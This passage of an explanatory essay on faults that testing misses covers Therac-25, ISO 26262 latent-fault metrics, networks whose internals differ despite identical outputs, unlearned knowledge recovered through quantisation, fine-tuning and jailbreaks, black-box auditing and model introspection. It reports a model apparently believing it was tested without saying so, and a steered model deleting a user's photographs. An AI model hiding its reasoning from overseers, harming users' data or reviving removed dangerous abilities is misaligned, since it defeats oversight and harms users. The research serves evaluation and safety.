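AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out remaining software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. Yet it gave, without justification, a probability of 10^-11 that the computer would select the wrong energy. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, draws the general lesson that the safety of software depends on the system in which it runs.

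Leveson and Turner warn against putting too much weight on a single bug, and put more blame on poor software engineering and a design that depended on software for safety. The case also can't show how often reused code causes harm, because it became famous only after people died. But it does show that years of safe use on one machine can be poor evidence that the same code is safe on another, if the first machine was masking the errors.

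### How a car-safety standard counts hidden faults

ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles (ISO, 2018), covers faults of this kind. Its hardware part classifies faults by how many must be present at once to cause danger. Some are dangerous on their own, either because no safety mechanism covers the component (*single-point* faults) or because the mechanism misses that particular fault (*residual* faults). Others are dangerous only in combination with another fault, and these are called *latent* if neither the car's own checks nor the driver notices them in time. A single drifting sensor in the steering controller would be a latent fault if nothing compared the sensors.

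The *latent-fault metric* measures how well a design avoids latent faults. Engineers first estimate how often each component fails, usually in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. They then subtract the faults that are dangerous on their own and work out what share of the rest is not latent. For example, suppose the safety-related hardware has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, of which 10 come from faults dangerous on their own and 120 from latent faults:

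```
latent-fault metric = 1 - latent / (total - single-point - residual)
                    = 1 - 120 / (1,000 - 10)
                    = 1 - 120 / 990
                    = 87.9%
```

The required score depends on how much safety the function demands. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines four levels, from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. The hardware part gives these targets, though a manufacturer may also derive its own from a similar, well-trusted design:

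| Safety level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate that does not come from faults dangerous on their own. In the example it is 1 - 10/1,000, or 99%, which just meets the target for level D. The latent-fault metric of 87.9% meets the target for level C but not for D. To reach the 90% required for D, the designers must cut the latent-fault rate from 120 FIT to 99 FIT.

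They can do this without making any component more reliable. Suppose all 120 FIT come from a backup circuit that fails at a rate of 300 FIT, and its self-test detects 60% of its faults. A better self-test that detects 90% would leave 30 FIT latent and raise the metric to 97%, even though the backup would still fail at the same rate.

A rate of 120 FIT is tiny for one car but noticeable in a fleet. A million cars that each run for 300 hours a year would develop about 36 latent faults a year. Each affected car would drive normally but lack one of its protections.

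The two metrics can differ widely for the same component. Texas Instruments' *Summary of ISO 26262 Safety Metrics at Device Level* (2021) estimates a latent-fault metric of 90.37% for one of the company's chips, which meets the target for level D, but a single-point metric of 80.75%, which is below even the level B target. The targets apply to the complete system, so a car maker can still use the chip if other parts cover its dangerous faults.

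ISO treats latent faults as a real but smaller danger by setting less strict targets for them. Even at level D, up to a tenth of the relevant failure rate may be latent, while faults dangerous on their own may account for at most a hundredth of the total. These design targets don't measure how often latent faults have led to accidents. They may change, since ISO opened a ballot on a draft of the next edition in October 2026.

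### Which hidden faults are worth looking for?

On this evidence, an output-neutral fault matters if it removes protection against another fault, as the broken voting unit and the wire stuck at 1 do. It also matters if it sits in a part that people are likely to reuse or modify, as the Therac bug did. That bug was close to output-neutral while the interlocks were in place. The mutant in the function that returns the larger number is harmless as long as the function only compares numbers. A defect in dead code is harmless unless somebody puts the code back into use.

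A fault can also stop mattering because the system has removed it. ISO gives the example of a flipped bit in a memory chip. An error-correcting code can deliver the right value to the processor and also write it back into the memory, which removes the fault. If the code only delivers the right value, the processor gets the same data, but the flipped bit remains in memory, and a second flip may be more than the code can correct.

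Finding every output-neutral fault would take far too much work. No algorithm can decide for every program whether a mutant is equivalent to the original, and checking by hand is slow even for small programs. ISO doesn't ask for an analysis of every combination of hardware faults. Engineers can usually stop at pairs, and count a fault as safe if it could cause danger only in combination with at least two other independent faults. They need to consider larger combinations if the design makes them relevant, for example if a car is meant to keep driving for a long time on its backup system after the main one fails.

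The cost also depends on how close a design comes to its target. Efody, in *Whose fault is it?*, describes how engineers can estimate the metrics for brief disturbances, such as a flipped bit, by simulating a random sample of them. The standard error of an estimated share p from N simulated faults is:

```
standard error = √( p × (1 - p) / N )
```

At level B, faults dangerous on their own may make up at most 10% of the total. If their true share is 5%, about 80 simulated faults are typically enough to put the estimate two standard errors below the limit. If it is 9%, the engineers need about 3,300, so they can spend money on either extra safety hardware or extra analysis. Efody also recommends not checking whether a disturbance that dies out before it reaches a memory element is completely safe or dangerous in combination with another fault. Finding out takes considerable work and doesn't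 change the metrics used for such faults, so Efody assumes the latter.

Removing a redundant part can be cheaper than testing it. According to *Fault Modeling and Simulation*, engineers can always simplify a circuit that contains an undetectable stuck wire by removing at least one gate or gate input. In the example of Friedman's result, they could delete the second term, and with it every fault that the term might hide. They can't remove a spare sensor or an interlock, because the system may need it one day, so such parts need their own tests. Engineers have tested some redundant systems by splitting them in half, testing each half separately and reconnecting them, but even this generally doesn't show that every component works.

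## Can networks with the same outputs differ inside in ways that matter?

A broken voting unit and the Therac bug did harm only after something around them failed or changed. Developers often train neural networks further, compress them to run on cheaper hardware and build them into new products. If two networks give the same outputs but respond differently to such changes, testing their present outputs misses a difference that matters to anyone who plans to modify them. Evidence on this comes from small networks that draw pictures and from language models from which developers tried to remove some knowledge.

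### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can list everything a language model would say, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to avoid this problem. Each network draws a single picture. It receives the position of one pixel, as coordinates x and y between -1 and 1 plus the distance from the centre, and returns that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on all 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 grid produces a picture that shows the network's whole behaviour on that grid. Every hidden neuron also produces one number per pixel, so the researchers could display each neuron as a picture too.

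The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more favourites, and the site mutated and recombined the networks that generated them to make the next 15. Visitors didn't have to aim for any particular picture, and some ended up with a skull. Its ancestors became symmetric first, looked like a face much later, and then looked like a skull.

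To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues first rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting all the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, this second network produced a skull that they call "effectively identical" to the original.

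The networks' outputs match closely, but not necessarily exactly. Training reduced the average squared error of the pixels without necessarily bringing it to zero, so a tester with the raw numbers might find differences too small to see. The networks can also compute colours for points between the pixels or outside the frame, where training did not make them agree. The proof that equal outputs mean equal verdicts therefore applies only approximately. Still, anyone who checks whether each network draws the right skull would pass both.

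The two networks' hidden neurons look very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network needs only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, neurons in all 12 hidden layers show irregular, finely detailed patterns that bear little resemblance to a skull, and the left and right halves match only in the final output.

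The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and changing another made it wink, while the picture remained a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a weight smeared or distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry.

Two formulas for a symmetric picture show how this can happen:

```
A:  brightness = w × |x|
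B:  brightness = w1 × max(x, 0) + w2 × max(-x, 0)
```

Formula A uses one weight for both halves of the picture, while formula B uses a separate weight for each half. If all the weights are 1, the two formulas give the same output for every x.

| | Brightness at x = -0.5 | Brightness at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, all weights 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, with w raised to 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, with w1 raised to 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

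Kumar and colleagues call the disorder in the trained network a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured if the network handles one concept, such as the shape common to both halves of a face, through several disconnected mechanisms, as formula B does. It is entangled if concepts that ought to vary independently affect each other. In a network trained to draw an apple, for example, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which has one mechanism for each concept and represents independent concepts separately. In Picbreeder's own apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side without changing the apple.

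### Is the trained network really worse?

The trained network did its task, which was to reproduce the pixels. It is faulty only under an internal specification that requires a network drawing a symmetric object to encode the shared shape once. Kumar and colleagues defend this specification because the network might later have to do other tasks, such as drawing a different skull.

The disorder might also come from describing a layer's activations neuron by neuron. They can be described along many other sets of axes, and the trained network might look tidy along some of them. Kumar and colleagues tried the axes along which the activations vary most, and the patterns looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed whole groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The Picbreeder pictures still changed in orderly ways, and those from the trained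 networks still became distorted. This makes it less plausible that the choice of axes explains the disorder, though nobody can try every set. The disorder also appeared in networks with a more common type of neuron, so the unusual mixture of neurons in Picbreeder networks doesn't explain it.

The cause is harder to establish, because the two skull networks differ in more than their training algorithm. The Picbreeder network started small and grew, and people with a taste for symmetry chose its ancestors. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were far more bloated than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent. The choice of pictures also favours Picbreeder, since each one was the output of an orderly network.

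The original comparison relied mainly on people looking at pictures. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, replaced this with a score. They changed each nonzero weight slightly, one at a time, and used an AI model that interprets images to check whether the picture still showed a skull, a butterfly or an apple. The score is the share of weights for which it did.

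They also tested whether *pruning*, which deletes parts of a trained network, could make gradient-trained networks more orderly. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0 on all three pictures. A new method, which deletes neurons that nearly duplicate others and then retrains the rest, scored above 0 on all three with the same number of weights left. Its score for the skull was only 5% at first, but its scores rose with better training algorithms. They also peaked at a different number of layers for each picture. A weight that does almost nothing passes the score's test as easily as one that controls the mouth, so a high score can reflect redundancy as well as order.

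Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, showed that gradient descent can find more orderly networks if the training rewards them. Two of the researchers had also worked on the skull experiment. They added a second network, which squeezes the first one's activations down to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild them. They trained the first network to reduce a combined loss, in which the compression error measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones:

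```
loss = task error + λ × compression error
```

Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the second term favours them. The resulting butterfly networks had visibly more symmetric neurons than an ordinary network and drew nearly the same picture, but they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The method also didn't work equally well from every random start.

The same researchers then looked for a practical benefit. They trained a small language-model-style network on division modulo 97, a type of arithmetic with 9,312 possible problems, using half of the problems for training and the other half for testing. Such networks often memorise the training problems quickly and learn to solve new ones only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. The extra loss shortened the delay considerably:

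| | Median steps to 99% on new problems, with weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Fastest version of the extra loss | 8,000 | 11,000 |

Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, is the usual way to speed up grokking. Without it, two of the eight runs with the fastest version did not reach 99% within four million steps. A compressing network with fixed random weights also sped up training, by up to three times, so part of the gain may have little to do with learning what regular patterns look like.

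This result concerns dormant faults. A network that has memorised its training problems gives wrong answers to new ones, so ordinary output tests expose it. The experiment suggests that orderly internals help a network learn, but it doesn't compare two finished networks with the same outputs.

### Do large models have the same defect?

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large language models also have fractured entangled representations, and that these make the models worse at generalising, creative work and learning new things. Their evidence is indirect. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. They conclude that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for adding different kinds of object.

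But these are wrong answers, which a tester found by changing the question. They are consistent with fracture but don't show that a model with correct answers has the defect. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have acquired a single method of addition, or it may have learned enough separate ones to cover the cases people try. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

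Evidence from newer models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which GPT-5's success at following instructions fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompts that didn't affect their meaning. They also cite several groups that found simple, regular shapes in language models' activations for counting, colours and days of the week. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in an orderly way and rarely covered ones less so. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that training can produce a patchwork, but agrees with the philosophers Erasmus and Brunet that some networks find simple structures that apply across their whole domain.

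More data might remove the disorder. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if one network had to draw two skulls, eight, or trillions. When Do and colleagues trained a single network on three different pictures, the orderly neurons that their pruning method had produced for single pictures disappeared. This is some evidence against the idea that more data would help, but three unrelated pictures have much less in common than three skulls, so a network gains less by sharing mechanisms among them.

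### Knowledge left behind after unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers usually train the model further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers but keeps its other abilities, then test it with questions about the topic. Passing is enough if the aim is only to stop the answers, but if the aim is to delete the knowledge, any that remains in the weights is a fault, even if no answer reveals it.

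Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked directly for remnants of unlearned knowledge. In two open models, they identified sets of weights that each promote words related to one concept, and compared them before and after unlearning. The unlearning methods they tested barely changed these weights. The models had mostly learned to suppress the knowledge while answering. When the researchers instead damaged the weights, the models lost the knowledge and became harder to trick into revealing it.

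Ordinary compression can undo the suppression. *Quantisation* rounds a model's weights to a small set of allowed values to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) quantised models that had undergone unlearning. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight.

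The explanation is that such methods change the weights very little. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, and the allowed values run from about -0.8 to 0.8:

| | Gap between allowed values | Original weight (0.52) becomes | Weight after unlearning (0.48) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (256 values) | 0.00625 | 0.519 | 0.481 |
| 4 bits (16 values) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rounding to 4 bits erases the change that unlearning made to a weight, so the weight ends up the same as if the unlearning had never happened. Rounding to 8 bits preserves most of the change, and in the experiments it left most of the forgetting intact. Larger changes to the weights survive compression better but are more likely to damage the model's other abilities.

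Further training can also bring knowledge back, but this is harder to interpret because the model may be learning the facts again. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had been trained to unlearn, then tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before the unlearning, so a model that once got 70% of the questions right would return to about 62%. Since the retraining never included the tested facts, the information must have remained in the weights.

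Fine-tuning can restore unlearned abilities even when the training data is unrelated to them. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied RMU, a method that disrupts a model's activations when a prompt touches on a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities. Ten such examples can't teach a model biology or hacking, so they must have removed the disruption.

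The same researchers also got dangerous answers from unmodified models by carefully adapting known *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In those cases the remnant was a dormant fault, because some input revealed it without any change to the model. The 21% in the compression study was already visible in the answers. The additional knowledge that appeared only after rounding may be output-neutral, or some prompt might have revealed it in the uncompressed model. Since nobody can try every prompt, no experiment has shown that a remnant in a language model is strictly output-neutral. The disorder in the skull network comes closer to meeting that standard, because the researchers could check every pixel.

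### When a copy of the outputs leaves the rest behind

Comparing the unlearning methods with one another doesn't show how much of the recovery comes from hidden knowledge and how much from fast learning. A better comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge, which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model without the unwanted material, then trained a second model, which had seen that material, to imitate the first one's outputs. The two behaved very similarly, but with a little further training the second picked up the unwanted ability much faster, so its weights still held something from its earlier training that its outputs didn't reveal.

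The researchers also used *distillation*, training a network with random initial weights to imitate a model that had undergone unlearning. The new network reproduced the model's behaviour but was much slower than the model to acquire the unwanted ability. It had learned only from the model's outputs, so it had little opportunity to pick up knowledge that those outputs didn't contain.

Kumar and colleagues had also trained a network, starting from random weights, on another network's outputs, in their case an image of a skull. The copy lacked the original's orderly structure. In both experiments the copy reproduced the behaviour but not the internals behind it. This was useful in the other experiment, because the missing internals held dangerous knowledge, but the skull copy lost a well-organised way of drawing a face.

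Thomas (2025) makes a similar argument in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, though it is theoretical and includes no experiments. Thomas argues that different internal mechanisms can agree on everything an observer measures and still respond differently when someone alters one part, and that training that rewards only accurate predictions puts little pressure on a system to find the right mechanism. Formulas A and B are a simple example, because no brightness reading can distinguish them until somebody changes a weight.

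The skull networks match each other's outputs more closely than the unlearned models match theirs, but the researchers exposed the difference between the skull networks by changing weights by hand, which few users ever do. Compression and fine-tuning are routine, so the remnants in the unlearned models are more likely to cause trouble in practice. To test whether disorder like that of the trained skull network also makes ordinary further training harder, one could train both skull networks to draw a skull with an open mouth and count the steps each needs. Kumar and colleagues expect the orderly network to adapt more easily, but their experiments varied weights without training either network on a new picture. According to a forthcoming report by Lehman and Stanley, cited by Sheppard and colleagues, orderly networks are also better at learning new things without forgetting old ones.

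## How far can a tester get without reading the internals?

Kumar and colleagues exposed the difference between their two skull networks by changing weights and looking at the resulting pictures. They didn't need to know beforehand what any weight did. A tester who never interprets a system's internals can still choose inputs more cleverly, record more of the output, disturb the system and watch how it responds, or ask the system about itself.

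Outputs also provide evidence about the actual system. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so findings about these may not hold for the model in use. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. The same test works on models with different designs, and the auditor doesn't have to see trade secrets.

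This is a good argument for querying a model instead of relying on its documentation, but not against reading the weights. The weights also belong to the specific model, and an auditor who has them can still run queries. The evidence also covers only the version tested, not a compressed or retrained copy. Cen and Alur add that an auditor cannot learn a developer's intentions or practices from queries. Queries might have shown that Facebook's news feed favoured emotional posts, but not that one of its objectives gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes".

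### When a finite set of tests is enough

Random tests only give a limit on the failure rate, such as 3/n. For some machines, though, a tester can rule out every wrong output with a finite set of tests. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. It should have two states:

| State | Insert a coin | Push the bar |
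|---|---|---|
| Locked | No response, becomes unlocked | "Locked", stays locked |
| Unlocked | No response, stays unlocked | "Free", becomes locked |

Suppose the tester can reset the turnstile before each test and knows that it has at most two states. Three tests are then enough:

```
push, push         →  locked, locked
coin, coin, push   →  -, -, free
coin, push, push   →  -, free, locked
```

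A push gives "locked" at the start and "free" after a coin, so the turnstile must have at least two states, and by assumption it has no more. Together, the tests try both inputs in both states, and a further push after each shows which state the turnstile has reached. If all the responses are right, every entry in the table is right, and so is the response to any longer sequence.

The proof fails if the turnstile may have a third state. A faulty turnstile that locks again on the third coin in a row passes all three tests. To catch it, the tester must allow for one extra state, which takes six tests, including coin, coin, coin, push. A classic procedure called the W-method produces such test sets. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows at most in proportion to:

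```
n² × i^(e+1)      n: states in the specification
                  i: possible inputs
                  e: extra states allowed for
```

The turnstile requires exactly 3 × 2^e tests, where e is the number of extra states, so 20 extra states require about three million tests. Software can easily have far more than 20 extra states, because each additional yes-or-no variable may double the total number of states. Ten such variables could give the turnstile 2,048 states, and the tester would need more than 10^616 tests.

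Unless the tester assumes something about the machine, no finite set of tests can rule out a fault. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine could behave correctly for N inputs and go wrong on the next.

Vaandrager and Melse show that the same tests cover more machines if the tester assumes that every state lies within a few inputs of a familiar one, rather than limiting the number of states. The 12 turnstile tests that allow for two extra states then also cover machines with up to 11 states, as long as every state is within two inputs of the start or of the state reached by the first coin. The tests can still miss a fault that needs a longer secret sequence, like the code of a combination lock.

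### Why the bound doesn't help with a language model

A language model has a finite number of states too. The text in its context window (the amount of text it can take into account) determines the probability of each possible next token, so each possible text counts as one state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) calculates that GPT-3, with its window of 2,048 tokens, has about 10^9632 possible steps from one text to the next. GPT-3's training data contained only 5 × 10^11 tokens.

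Even without nonsense, there are too many possible texts to test. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) proposes counting only meaningful texts, in which just a few tokens can follow each word. Their number still grows exponentially with length. With ten plausible tokens at each position, GPT-3's 2048-token window would allow 10^2048 texts.

The turnstile tests work because many sequences of coins and pushes lead to the same two states, so a few tests cover them all. To do the same with a language model, a tester would need to know which texts the model treats alike, and nobody has a reliable list of those.

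Testers who can't prove that a system is free of faults can still search for them efficiently. In *black-box checking*, a program builds a provisional model of the system from its responses, looks for a sequence of inputs that would make the model break a written requirement, and tries it on the real system. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested this on 77 benchmarks taken from real network protocols and controllers. Where the program could learn the complete model, checking the provisional models found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the final model. In one difficult set of benchmarks, it found 94% of the violations, even though it could not always learn the complete model. All the systems were deterministic and had a fixed list of inputs, so the percentages don't carry over to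 language models.

### An audit by queries alone

An AI system can also choose the queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict either death or a combination of death and dependency six months later. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. The researchers did not tell it that they had planted flaws, and it could only send in patient data and read the predictions.

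| Planted flaw | Example | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for one group | Women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
| Sudden step in risk | A jump above the age of 69 | 24 of 24 |
| Known risk factor reversed | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 |

The first two kinds of flaw changed the log-odds, a scale for probabilities, by 1. A reduction of that size lowers a risk of 50% to 27%. All three misses came from the model with the smallest reversed effect. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result is best read as 23 of 24 flaws found, not as 72 independent trials.

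GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed:

| What the failed reports described | Number |
|---|---|
| A real effect, but smaller than the check required | 412 |
| An effect that held for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Nothing that the researchers could find in the model | 164 |

The check required an effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a risk from 50% to 56%. Nearly all of the 412 small effects were steps in two kinds of model built from steps, so GPT-6 Astra had described these models correctly but listed normal features as problems. Only the 164 reports in the last row, 15% of those checked, may have been entirely false. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results.

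In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem listed. But 21 of 24 runs on sound models also listed at least one problem, and the first one passed the check in only six. So a user who doesn't know whether a model is faulty can't simply trust the first problem listed.

A purpose-built script found all 24 flaws. Its programmers knew which three kinds to look for and gave it a list of known risk factors. GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the three kinds but included no such list. Neither result shows how well an auditor would find a kind of flaw it hadn't been told to look for.

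Access to the weights made little difference on the two neural networks where Liu and Yang tried it. When GPT-6 Astra could read the weights, its formula for imitating the networks explained 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% when it couldn't. But these were tiny networks with 25 inputs. Every planted flaw changed the predictions for at least 1% of patients, so the audit doesn't show whether queries could find a fault triggered by one input in a million.

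### Recording more of the output

Some faults and corrected errors show up only in something the tester hasn't recorded, such as the multiplexer's brief glitch or the timing of a button press. A program that silently retries a failed step, for example, may return the right answer late. To notice the delay, the tester has to know how long the step normally takes.

A model's output probabilities can reveal a change that doesn't show in the words it chooses. In *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues steered an open model towards a chosen concept (*concept injection*) and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. The model almost always answered "no", but the injection made "yes" slightly more probable.

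A model's stated confidence can help a tester detect an internal change even when its answer stays the same. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the computations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but it tended to state less confidence in that answer after a real change. Given one altered and one unaltered run, a tester using only the stated confidence would correctly pick the altered one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

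A model's written reasoning may contain information that its final answer omits. Ferrara notes that this has happened with politically sensitive topics in DeepSeek-R1. But the reasoning can also be incomplete. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases where Claude Opus 4.6 apparently thought it was being tested but didn't write this down. The researchers had to examine the model's activations to discover this.

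### Disturbing the system

A tester can modify a system to create a different one, whose outputs may reveal a fault that never affected the original's outputs. The tester could reverse a component's signal, add random noise to the weights, round them or train the model further. These changes require some access to the internals, but no understanding of them.

In a system that takes a majority vote among three units, a tester who can reverse one unit's answer before the vote needs far fewer tests to find a broken unit. Exposing one took about 1.5 million ordinary tests when the other two were very reliable. When the tester reverses one unit's answer, the vote is still right if the other two units work, but if one of them is broken, there are two wrong votes and the system fails. Two tests will therefore almost certainly reveal the fault, whichever unit is broken, if the tester reverses the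 first unit's answer in one and the second unit's in the other.

Random noise can expose the difference between the two formulas for a symmetric picture, one with a single weight for both halves and the other with a separate weight for each. Suppose every weight starts at 1 and the tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The picture from the first formula stays perfectly symmetric. In the second, the brightness at x = 0.5 differs from that at x = -0.5 by:

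```
difference         = 0.5 × (noise in w1 - noise in w2)
standard deviation = 0.5 × √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.07
```

The tester doesn't need to know what the weights do, only that the picture should be symmetric.

Testers often don't know how a sound system should respond to a disturbance. Enough noise will ruin any network, so a failure after a disturbance doesn't by itself show an earlier fault. The tester needs a sound system for comparison, or a property that ought to survive the disturbance, such as a symmetry. A network that repairs some of the damage can also hide the difference between a sound system and a faulty one. A clean result covers only the disturbances tried. For example, rounding a network's weights to 4 bits can bring back unlearned knowledge that rounding to 8 bits leaves hidden.

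### Asking the system

A language model's answer to a question about its internals is also an output, so asking can reveal a fault only if the fault changes the answer.

Researchers have tested this with concept injection because they know what they changed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models sometimes noticed and named an injected concept. Claude Opus 4.1 identified about 20% of the injections across 50 concepts, according to The Decoder's *Language models can perceive some of their own internal states*.

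Later experiments have mostly used open models, whose activations anyone can change. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested Google's Gemma3-27B before and after removing an internal direction that makes it refuse requests. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a Qwen model accurate information about how AI introspection might work, which raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to detect injections, then testing them on new concepts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) covers models that also process images. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara injected a pattern associated with descriptions of pain.

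| Model and condition | Study | Injections detected | False alarms | Concept named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | *Did I See It or Think It?* | 61% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, informative prompt | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | 0.6 points above plain prompt | Not given as a rate |
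| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | *Steering Awareness* | 95.5% | 0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pain pattern | Ferrara | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last three rows concern the same base model, so the detection rate depends heavily on the prompt, the training and what the researchers inject. The pain pattern did affect Qwen2.5-32B. When the model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under a pattern for sadness. A tester would therefore have learned more from the model's choices than from asking how it felt. A simple probe could also distinguish pain from sadness in the activations almost perfectly.

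A high detection rate can be misleading, because injection may simply make a model more likely to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, injection raised the score for "yes" as much on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater as on the detection question. This bias doesn't explain every result, since injection did not increase false "yes" answers to unrelated questions in *Did I See It or Think It?*.

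Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their internals from manipulated input, which suggests that they only notice that something is unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) still counts this as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. Such reports would be useful for finding faults whether or not they count as introspection, but if strange prompts also trigger them, they will produce more false alarms in ordinary use than in the laboratory.

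When faults are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a fault, and a model detects faults as well as the modified Gemma3-27B detected injections. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 64 of the 100 faults and raise about 7,300 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. The unmodified model raised no false alarms in the experiment, but at its detection rate it would catch only 11 of the 100 faults.

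Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated several of these experiments on a wide range of models and concluded that the results are "fairly messy" and that other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the most advanced closed models, which may be better at introspection. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests that introspection is limited there too. It describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report when asked, while Claude is less able to report the rest of its processing. A fault outside that set would be harder to find by asking the model.

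Training can extend what a model reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small set of extra weights that researchers train on many models with known behaviours, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. These weights are meant to make a new model describe what it has learned. But success on one kind of change may not carry over to another. The models in *Steering Awareness* detected new concepts well, whereas Ferrara found that models trained to report some emotional states often reported no state when given a new one. Developers can only train on changes they know how to make, so a model may also fail to report a fault they didn't anticipate.

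## What do white-box methods add?

Reading the weights barely helped GPT-6 Astra imitate two tiny neural networks. Nobody can predict a large language model's behaviour by reading its billions of weights one by one, so researchers mostly study its activations. Studying activations might reveal a fault before it changes any output, or explain one that already has.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, could itself serve as evaluation. Their example is models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets, such models could often give the right answer after seeing only one sentence, so a high score didn't show that they had compared the two. An evaluator who could see how a model reached its answers might notice a failure to compare the sentences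 before it caused a mistake.

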